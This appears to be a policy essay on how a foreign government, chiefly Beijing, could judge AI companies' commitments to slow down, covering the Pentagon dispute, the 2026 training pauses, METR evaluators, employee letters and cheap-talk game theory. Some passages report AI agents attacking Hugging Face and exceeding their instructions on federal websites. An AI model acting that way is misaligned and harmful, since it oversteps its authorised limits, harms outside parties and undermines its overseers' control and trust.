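The appeals court's ruling makes it harder for an AI company to reassure China. Under the ruling, the Pentagon can exclude a supplier because of how it trained its model, even if the supplier means no harm. Patell and Guest suggested that developers could train their models to respect other countries' sovereignty. If Anthropic trained the models it offered the Pentagon this way, officials could exclude the company by arguing that Claude might refuse an order during a war. A rehearing could change that, and the ruling does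 not stop a company from building such limits into models it sells to other customers.

The Pentagon's side has a serious argument. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that armed forces cannot plan properly if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. A commander needs to know before an operation whether the software will work. But the Pentagon could have met this need by buying from another supplier, as Amodei had offered to help it do, without forbidding its contractors from using Claude in unrelated work.

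### Defence work and arms control

Defence companies have contributed to arms control before. Lockheed built missiles for American submarines and worked on the satellites that photographed Soviet missile sites. The arms agreements of 1972 relied on such satellites to check compliance. An agreement on AI might need American companies with staff who hold security clearances to help judge whether a Chinese data centre was doing what Beijing claimed. Pentagon work therefore does not prove that a company's calls for cooperation are insincere. It does not make them more credible either, since Lockheed would have sold missiles and satellites whatever it thought of the treaties.

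Contracts can also carry limits, but the ones in this dispute would do little to reassure Beijing. The limits on surveillance protect Americans. Anthropic accepted offensive hacking and supported lawful foreign intelligence work, and Chinese networks are an obvious target for both. The limits on autonomous weapons could protect Chinese soldiers, but Anthropic objected mainly because current models are unreliable, so much of its objection would disappear if the models improved enough.

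A company could ask the Pentagon for limits that matter more to China, such as a ban on using its models in any decision to launch nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans would keep control of that decision, so the Pentagon would give up little by agreeing. OpenAI's contract may already cover part of this, because it bars the company's models from taking high-stakes decisions that require a human's approval. The excerpts OpenAI has published do not mention nuclear weapons.

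### What Anthropic's refusal cost and what it showed

Anthropic's refusal is some of the strongest evidence that an AI company will keep a limit when doing so is expensive. Amodei refused even after the government had told him what it would do to his company. A company that had adopted its limits for show could have accepted the Pentagon's wording and claimed that the law already prevented abuse. Google, by comparison, gave up its weapons pledge without any such threat.

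The refusal may also have benefited Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company, which suggests that its stand could help it recruit. The government told Lin that Anthropic's valuation had risen since the ban, though she attributed the lack of lasting damage to her injunction. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul, about 400 times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. But in February Amodei could not have counted on a favourable ruling, so the refusal was still a risk when he made it, despite the company's later success.

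The harder problem for a Chinese official is that the refusal showed only that Anthropic would accept a loss to stop its own government from using Claude in ways the company considered dangerous or wrong, not that it would accept one to slow down alongside China. In the same statement, Amodei said the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That figure, which is Anthropic's own, is higher than the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. By the same reasoning, giving up that revenue is a costly signal that Anthropic means what it says about keeping AI from China.

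So the official has good reason to believe both of Anthropic's messages, but there is least evidence for the part of the cooperation message that concerns her most, a joint slowdown. Chinese commentary has not always credited the company even for its quarrel with the Pentagon. In September, Global Times cited the $200 million ceiling and the classified work as proof of Anthropic's ties to the security establishment, without mentioning the ban.

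The refusal also hurt Anthropic politically, which other companies will have noticed. Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a think tank aligned with Trump has used Anthropic's own warnings about powerful AI against it in the appeals court. Anthropic argues that if the ruling stands, American companies risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If companies come to expect punishment, fewer will refuse, and a foreign government will learn less about a company from its agreement to Pentagon demands.

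### What an outsider can see

A foreign government can read the Pentagon's contract notices and the companies' usage policies and deal announcements. These show the parties, dates and maximum values of the contracts, but usually not what the armed forces do with a model or how much of the money paid to a contractor such as Palantir goes to the model's developer. OpenAI published only selected clauses of its Pentagon contract, and Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that critics doubt whether the contract's limits will hold under existing law.

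The lawsuits made an unusual amount of information public. The court record in California includes three months of emails between Amodei and Michael, the Pentagon's four-page justification for the designation, and a description of how Claude runs on military systems. Beijing would probably have learned little of this if the two sides had settled quietly.

The same record shows that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. It had no access to users' prompts and no technical way to enforce its two limits, which were only contract terms. If an officer had broken them, Anthropic might never have found out. OpenAI has a better chance of noticing a breach because it has filters and cleared employees, but those employees could not lawfully tell a foreign government about classified work. Beijing would have to rely on OpenAI to end the contract, and even then it might not learn why.

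## Pauses, delays and outside inspectors

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about what the US government could do with Claude, not how fast anyone should develop AI. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed down somewhat, which is closer to what Beijing would want from a joint slowdown. The table groups their actions by Quek's four kinds of cost.

| Action | Main kind of cost | Size |
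|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses part of its training, August | Sunk | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run |
| OpenAI pauses training of its latest models, September | Sunk | Until OpenAI is confident of its safeguards |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Instalment | Lost sales for as long as the model stays shelved |
| Anthropic admits embedded evaluators, October | Tied hands | Damage to its reputation if they report a breach |
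| Anthropic delays its next model's pretraining, November | Sunk | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic waits before using a new model in capability research, November | Instalment | 14 days for each model that advances the frontier |

None of these is mainly a reducible cost, although safety work done during a pause may later improve a company's products. Beijing would want to know whether a company that opposed any slowdown would have done the same, and whether outsiders could confirm what the company did.

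### OpenAI's pauses

A month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. The attack was one reason for the pause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives a second reason, early evidence that the upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems better and monitor its models more closely. The extra monitoring, which will continue after the pause, adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers.

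A company unwilling to accept binding limits would probably have done most of this too, because a developer whose agents have just attacked another firm has to worry about lawsuits, investigations and frightened customers. If 95% of willing companies and 80% of unwilling ones would have paused, a Chinese official who had put the chance of OpenAI accepting binding limits at 20% should raise it only to 23% after seeing the pause.

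The September pause also followed bad news. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. The company expected to have to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged. Its willingness to stop more than once has some value, but OpenAI alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume.

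On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Shelving a nearly finished product loses sales sooner than pausing a training run does, and OpenAI's competitors kept selling their models. Commercial caution could also explain the decision, since few businesses want a model that takes unauthorised actions. The halt is the easiest of the six actions to check from abroad because a release would be public, but observers in Beijing cannot tell whether OpenAI is using the model internally to help build the next one.

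Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) at the start of September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. A foreign government needs predictability even more than Adler does, because it has to plan for what American companies will do next year and can learn little about that from two pauses that each followed an embarrassment.

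### Anthropic's six weeks

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Some headlines, including Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, could give the impression that the company had postponed a release. The main purposes of the delay were to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if progress by January did not satisfy the company.

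This makes the delay more informative than OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic was not responding to an emergency. The delay was also fairly large. Amodei estimated that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that, according to the essay's notes, smaller-scale research continued, so the real loss is smaller. But Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects, which adds to the loss.

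In January 2026, Amodei had argued that a lead would give democracies time to build AI carefully. Anthropic was now using some of its lead for that purpose. It had arguably used more earlier in the year, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei's estimate that the delay probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

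An official in Beijing would notice that one of the two purposes of the six-week delay was to prevent theft of the model, and that Chinese hackers are among the obvious suspects. Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters and, Mathur reports, found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. A company that cared only about staying ahead of China would want these security improvements too, and might accept the delay to get them. Only the alignment work is hard to explain that way, and Anthropic has not said how it divided the time between security and alignment.

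Another possible motive for the delay is Anthropic's share price. Anthropic had listed its shares eleven days before the essay, and they rose 15.9% on the day it appeared, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence of this motive, because MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy them. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus of 26 October, before it could know how investors would react. Tech Trenches, a blog scornful of the essay, argues that the prospectus is a reason to believe Anthropic did delay something, since a false statement there carries legal risk. The blog also reports that Anthropic explained the delay in the prospectus as a way to protect the model's weights from theft.

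Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished training one generation of models and would have turned to refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That may be enough for an American reader, but the Chinese government would want a better guarantee than the possibility of an employee speaking out.

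### Fourteen days

Amodei announced a second restriction in the same essay. Whenever Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its researchers will wait 14 days before using it to develop more capable successors. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt. He called this an experiment and a small first step towards legal limits on recursive self-improvement, which he wants to include a wait of 60 to 90 days.

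*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Such forecasts rest on many guesses, but this reason does not depend on the exact number. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was harsher, comparing the offer to a car that slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when it ought to stop, in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

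The wait restricts the use of AI to build better AI, which is what matters most to a rival. But 14 days is short enough that an unwilling company could adopt the rule for publicity, and it might spend much of that time testing the new model anyway. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work, and Amodei did not say that anyone would check.

### Six people from METR

Anthropic's evaluators are the obvious people to check both the delay and the 14-day wait. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged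 information or the design of the models.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR may challenge these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission. Reuters had earlier reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outsiders could say because they feared losing trade secrets.

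Providing six desks costs Anthropic little, but if the company later breaks a promise, METR can say so, and investors, customers and regulators can punish it. Hosting the evaluators is therefore a way for Anthropic to commit itself to its promises. The strength of that commitment depends on what METR is free to publish, and the early evidence is mixed. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic let METR publish this two weeks before the company's listing. But the finding might have pleased investors as much as it alarmed others, and Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

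A company unwilling to slow down could still have reasons to welcome evaluators. Reuters notes that AI companies present outside evaluation as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing down. The companies also choose their own evaluators. The White House accord of September, which Anthropic signed, includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators, so a company that refused would look worse than one that agreed.

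Altman promised in a September post on X that OpenAI would adopt the same approach, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The value of that pledge depends on the access OpenAI provides. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises both companies' commitments but argues that neither has delivered fully employee-like access, because both have intellectual property to hide.

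### The pledge Anthropic removed

Under its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic set safeguards for each level of AI capability and committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place before reaching the next level. It replaced the policy on 24 February 2026 and no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The company's main justification, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, is that the risk of catastrophe depends on what every leading developer does, and that Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

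Anthropic's decision to drop its old pledge should worry Beijing more than anything else in the company's record. The pledge was the nearest thing any of these companies had to a binding limit, and Anthropic dropped it, as Google dropped its weapons pledge. The penalty seems to have been small, since investors paid a record sum for Anthropic's shares nine months later. If so, the pledge did not constrain Anthropic much even while it was in force.

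Under the new condition, Anthropic is also less committed to pausing the closer its competitors come, so a Chinese developer would weaken the commitment by catching up. Anthropic could answer that this is honest, and that a pledge it would have broken under pressure was worth little. In June it asked the industry to build a shared, verifiable way to slow down or pause, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. A promise to slow down if others do is a reasonable opening offer to a rival, but to make that offer to China, Anthropic would have to say what Chinese developers must do.

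However, Anthropic's six-week delay came during a close race, and no rule obviously required it. The company behaved better in November than its February policy suggested it would. Beijing may give it some credit for that, but would still benefit more from a rule it could use to predict the next delay.

### Chips bought during a pause

Both companies kept buying computing power while they slowed their training. A delay sets a company back less if it keeps adding chips. If its computing power doubles every year, a training run that starts six weeks late can use about 8% more, which makes up for part of the delay.

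Buying chips is not strong evidence of bad faith, because the companies need them to serve customers, test models and run the monitoring that OpenAI has added. But a company that meant to accept a slower pace for years, rather than just a late start, could cancel some of its orders. A company unwilling to slow down would find that very expensive. Beijing could also check cancelled orders more easily than a date on an internal calendar, since data centres show up on satellite images and Anthropic, as a listed company, now has to publish its accounts.

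### Inspectors whom Beijing would believe

METR reports to the public, so Chinese officials can already read its findings, but they cannot see the evidence behind them. Anthropic says it withholds some information about computing power and training because it is commercially sensitive, and a rival would need exactly that information to judge how fast the company is progressing. METR is also an American organisation that works at Anthropic's invitation, so a suspicious government would trust it little more than it trusts Anthropic.

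One remedy is to let a third party see the unredacted evidence and report a narrow conclusion to both governments. Inspectors from third countries did similar work under the Korean armistice of 1953, which set up a commission of officers from four countries to check that neither side brought in reinforcements. The American-led command picked Sweden and Switzerland, while North Korea and China picked Poland and Czechoslovakia. Each side soon accused the other of cheating, and the inspections ended in 1956, so choosing inspectors whom both sides accept does not guarantee that inspections will last.

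An AI version could start small. For example, an engineer from Singapore and one from Switzerland could work alongside METR to confirm that Anthropic did not begin pretraining before January and to verify roughly how much computing power it used once it began. They would not need to see the model's design, which even METR is not allowed to see. Anthropic could propose this itself, though the US government would probably have to approve it.

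The inspectors would also need a rule to check. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed one for AI developers. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, who pause related work too. Everyone resumes only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. Extending the scheme to Chinese companies would give Beijing the predictability that the pauses of 2026 lack. Chinese developers would also learn from a notice that a dangerous capability was within reach, and some might hurry to build it. The notice would therefore have to be vague about how the model gained the capability, and inspectors would have to be in place on both sides before any developer sent a notice.

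Even then, a verified pause at Anthropic would bind only Anthropic. Beijing would want the same inspectors at OpenAI, Google and xAI, and Washington would want them at DeepSeek and Alibaba. Condon reports that in the same week Trump agreed with Xi to share information on AI dangers, he said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

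## Employees who sign warnings their employers' lobbying contradicts

AI company employees already have most of the access a foreign inspector would want. Since 2023, many have signed public warnings about the technology they build. The table lists the main statements alongside what the signers' employers wanted from Washington at about the same time.

| Statement | Signatories | What employers wanted |
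|---|---|---|
| May 2023, on extinction risk | More than 350 people at first, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis | Licences for the most capable models (OpenAI, Microsoft) |
| June 2024, on a right to warn | 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | More data centres and a US-led coalition (OpenAI) |
| October 2025, on banning superintelligence | More than 50,000, nearly all from outside the companies | 100 gigawatts of new power a year (OpenAI) |
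| February 2026, on military use | Nearly 900 Google and OpenAI staff by March | Classified Pentagon work (OpenAI) |
| April 2026, on classified work | More than 580 Google staff | Classified Pentagon work (Google) |
| July 2026, on pacing AI | 1,134 staff of several companies at launch | US-led standards (OpenAI); a crackdown on distillation (Anthropic) |

### One sentence in 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and many of their researchers signed it.

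The companies' requests to Washington that month were consistent with the sentence. Altman had told senators on 16 May that an agency should license the most capable models, and Microsoft proposed much the same nine days later. OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels is harder to reconcile with it, because the company had argued in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. Even so, someone could believe that GPT-3 was harmless but that its distant successors would be deadly.

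Once the chief executives had signed, their employees risked nothing by signing too. The sentence also did not specify anything a company should do or give up, so an executive could cite it to support either a treaty with China or keeping chips from China.

### Letters that employers did not want

The June 2024 letter was riskier to sign, and all four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported that they wanted protection from retaliation.

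Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who did give his name, had left OpenAI without promising not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped such agreements that May, after the press reported on them. But Platformer noted that the signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details, which people bound by confidentiality often can't disclose.

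The sharpest conflict between staff and lobbyists came that summer over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for the largest models and protected employees who reported dangers. OpenAI opposed it in August, arguing that the federal government should regulate such models and that the bill would slow innovation. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, including some from OpenAI, urged the governor to sign the bill, but he vetoed it. Anthropic's staff had less reason to object to their employer's position, because the company had concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

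In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. Five days later, OpenAI asked the White House science office for 100 gigawatts of new power capacity a year, warning that China was adding far more than the United States. An OpenAI employee who signed the statement was asking for a ban on what the company was raising money to build, which few people can do comfortably while working there.

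### Project Maven and the Pentagon deal of 2026

Staff pressure has changed company policy at least once. In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage as part of choosing targets. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to withdraw Google from the project, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google told its staff it would not renew the contract, a few days before it published its AI Principles. Fortune (2026) reports that the protest made Google wary of any project for the American defence industry.

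Google's withdrawal did not end Maven, because the Pentagon continued it with other suppliers, including Palantir. A foreign government watching would have seen employees stop their own company's involvement, but not the United States' pursuit of the project.

In February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Google and OpenAI staff tried again with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked the leaders of both companies to hold to Anthropic's two limits (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). More than 100 Google AI employees made a similar demand to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, The Decoder reported. By 10 March the open letter had nearly 900 signatures, according to Fortune (2026).

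The day after the letter appeared, Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits (Axios, *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, 2026). But the contract he announced that night allowed all lawful uses. Pressure from staff may have helped tighten the surveillance terms afterward, though Amodei's public criticism may also have contributed. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the deal.

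On 27 April, more than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. They wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). The next day Google confirmed that it had agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", The Next Web reported.

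About one in 20 Google employees signed the Maven letter in 2018, compared with about one in 300 for the letter of April 2026, although the later letter's organisers had little time and were mainly recruiting AI researchers. Protesting also looked riskier by then, because Google had fired about 50 people in 2024 after sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government. The company also had more military business to protect. Its cloud chief had described Maven to staff as a $9 million contract, but by 2026, as The Next Web noted, Google had a share of a $9 billion cloud contract and had made Gemini available to three million Pentagon personnel.

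In February 2026, Google dropped out of a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review. Objections from inside the company can apparently still stop Google from working on a particular weapon, even if they can't stop it from selling a general-purpose model that might help to run one.

The April letter was more interesting to Beijing than the February one. The February signatories wanted to protect Americans from surveillance and keep humans in control of weapons. The April letter called for refusing all classified work, which would also have kept Gemini out of secret American operations against China.

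### A warning with the company's approval

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which Amodei and more than 1,200 others eventually signed in July, is not a case of staff defying their employers. It says that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and so asks Washington to back international work on tools for pacing automated AI research.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list made on launch day, counted 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

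With that much approval, most of them risked little by signing. They could also sign for quite different reasons. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes comments that signatories added. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works elsewhere, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. In Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said they did not want a pause.

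Of the 1,134 people on the launch-day list, 267 signed anonymously, including some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. If nearly a quarter of the signatories hid their names from the public even on a statement their chief executives liked, the launch-day count probably understates how many employees would support something stronger.

Meta's staff signed without that kind of support from their employer. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that on the day Meta's chief scientist signed the statement, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival companies' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta declined to comment on the statement. A Meta employee's signature is therefore better evidence of the signatory's own beliefs than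 an Anthropic employee's, but worse evidence of what the employer would do.

The July statement left out half of its two endorsers' lobbying rather than contradicting it. That month OpenAI was asking for a US-led "democratic AI stack", and Anthropic wanted a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", as Simon Willison noted on his blog. The statement calls for an international effort without naming China or mentioning chip controls, so employees could sign it whether they would lift the controls in return for a Chinese slowdown or never lift them. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who described himself as a foreign national, wrote in his comment that a US-supported effort mattered for "the liberties of the free world".

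Critics asked why the signatories needed Washington. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive. That is a fair question for Amodei, who can delay a model and later did, but not for a junior engineer, who can stop only by resigning.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher at Anthropic, signed the July statement and resigned six weeks later. On 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked previously, were "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and said the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

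Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares vested. Someone who wanted publicity and money could have waited until November. He also criticised OpenAI even though he still held shares in it and so had a financial reason not to damage the company.

Coxon's posts had more than 115 million views within about a day. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, his post drew 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because by September most Americans opposed the rapid building of data centres.

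He wrote that his colleagues carry on because, although they understand the stakes, they believe nobody else will act responsibly and feel they must get there first. He told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead, though he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors. If he is right, Anthropic's staff also fear a Chinese lead in private, and the company's warnings to Congress are not just lobbying. That should make the company seem more honest to Beijing, but also harder to persuade to stop racing.

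Amodei was already calling for mandatory government vetting of the most capable models (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and Anthropic was not lobbying against safety rules at the time. Coxon wanted to go further and suggested "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Amodei published his call to slow down four days after Coxon resigned. The resignation may have added to the pressure on Amodei, but he had signed the July statement and is unlikely to have worked out a three-step plan in four days.

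### What an outsider can learn from staff

Employees know things that a foreign government cannot easily find out, such as how fast AI is taking over research. Their warnings are good evidence that people inside the companies are afraid, and somewhat weaker evidence that the fear is justified. The Institute for Progress examined the July statement and found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. It thought researchers had a weaker understanding of how much this automation would speed up AI development and what risks it would bring.

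A Chinese official who wants to know whether a company would accept binding limits learns little when it endorses a statement that asks for tools but no immediate slowdown. Suppose she puts the chance at 20%, and thinks that 90% of willing companies and 75% of unwilling ones would endorse the statement. The endorsement raises her estimate to 23%. A resignation might not affect it at all, since people resign when they expect their employer not to change. She can learn more from how a company responds when its staff ask for something expensive. Google took one day to respond to such a request in April.

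Employees do not set company policy, just as the Manhattan Project scientists who petitioned President Truman in 1945 did not decide how he used the bomb. But they are scarce, and they have made a company reverse a decision on a matter much larger than Maven. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he came back. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The employees were defending their chief executive and, with a large share sale pending, their own wealth. No comparable proportion of any company's staff has threatened to leave over safety or over China.

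Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 may make such threats easier. Once employees can sell their shares, they can afford to resign, and more of them might speak as Coxon did. But they would give up less than he did, so outsiders would learn less from each resignation.

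## How Washington, regulators and investors read the same statement

Most people outside an AI company can't ask its chief executive what he meant and have only his public words. When Amodei called for slower AI development on 12 September 2026, Beijing might have welcomed evidence that Anthropic would accept limits, while the Trump administration wanted American companies to keep racing and investors wanted to know what Anthropic's shares would be worth. This is the multiple-audience problem, the difficulty of making one public statement to listeners who reward different answers.

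### When a public statement can be honest

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, asked when listeners can believe a speaker who faces no penalty for lying. In their model, the speaker knows which of two types it is, but its two audiences don't. Each audience chooses between two actions, one suited to each type. Farrell and Gibbons set the speaker's payoff from an audience to zero if that audience mistakes the speaker's type, so the other payoffs measure what the speaker gains or loses when an audience learns the truth.

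Suppose the speaker is an AI company that is either willing or unwilling to accept binding limits, with these invented payoffs:

| Type of company | Beijing learns the truth | Washington learns the truth | Both learn the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | v₁ = +3 | w₁ = −1 | +2 |
| Unwilling | v₂ = −2 | w₂ = +5 | +3 |

Beijing can believe what the company says in private only if v₁ and v₂ are both at least zero, because otherwise one type of company would do better by posing as the other. For Washington, the same condition applies to w₁ and w₂. In public the company has to tell both governments the same thing, so honesty requires v₁ + w₁ and v₂ + w₂ each to be at least zero.

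With these figures, neither government could believe what a company told it privately. An unwilling company would tell Chinese officials it was willing, to avoid losing 2, and a willing company would tell American officials it was unwilling, to avoid losing 1. In public, a willing company that posed as unwilling would avoid losing 1 in Washington but forgo 3 in Beijing, and an unwilling company that posed as willing would avoid losing 2 in Beijing but forgo 5 in Washington. Both types therefore tell the truth in public. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, and give the example of a firm that wants bond-rating agencies to think its profits are high and its union to think they are low. Neither audience could believe what the firm said privately, but both may be able to believe what it says in front of the other.

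If a willing company's loss in Washington rises from 1 to 5, its total falls from +2 to −2. It would then pose as unwilling in public as well, so nobody could learn anything from what either type said.

People seem to behave somewhat as the theory predicts. Battaglini and Makarov's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* reports a laboratory experiment in which senders passed on more information when the theory allowed for honest talk, and adding a second audience changed what they communicated.

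### Why a company might send both messages

AI companies have mostly avoided choosing between calling for international safety cooperation and urging the United States to lead. The first message suits a company that is willing to cooperate, and the second suits one that is not. If both kinds of company send both messages, governments cannot tell them apart by their statements and have to rely on what they already believed.

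Staying ambiguous can benefit a company greatly. Suppose Beijing gives the company the benefit of the doubt, while Washington takes it for a loyal competitor in the race. A willing company then keeps its 3 in Beijing and loses nothing in Washington, instead of getting the 2 it would get by being clear. An unwilling company gets 5 instead of 3. Both types therefore prefer to stay "inscrutable", in Farrell and Gibbons's term, even though a clear public statement would have been credible.

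Two governments can rationally start from the same information and act differently, because they may fear different mistakes. If Beijing put the chance that a company was willing at 20%, it would treat the company as a partner only if missing a willing company did more than four times as much harm as trusting an unwilling one. Chinese officials probably worry more about misplaced trust. If Beijing distrusts the company by default, a willing company gains nothing by sending both messages and would gain 2 by speaking clearly. With the higher penalty in Washington, however, it would lose 2 by speaking clearly, so it would keep sending both.

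How much Beijing should infer from the mixed messages therefore depends on how severely Washington punishes a company for stating its position clearly. Events in the autumn of 2026 provided some evidence of how severe that punishment is.

### A hoax or a bid for regulatory capture

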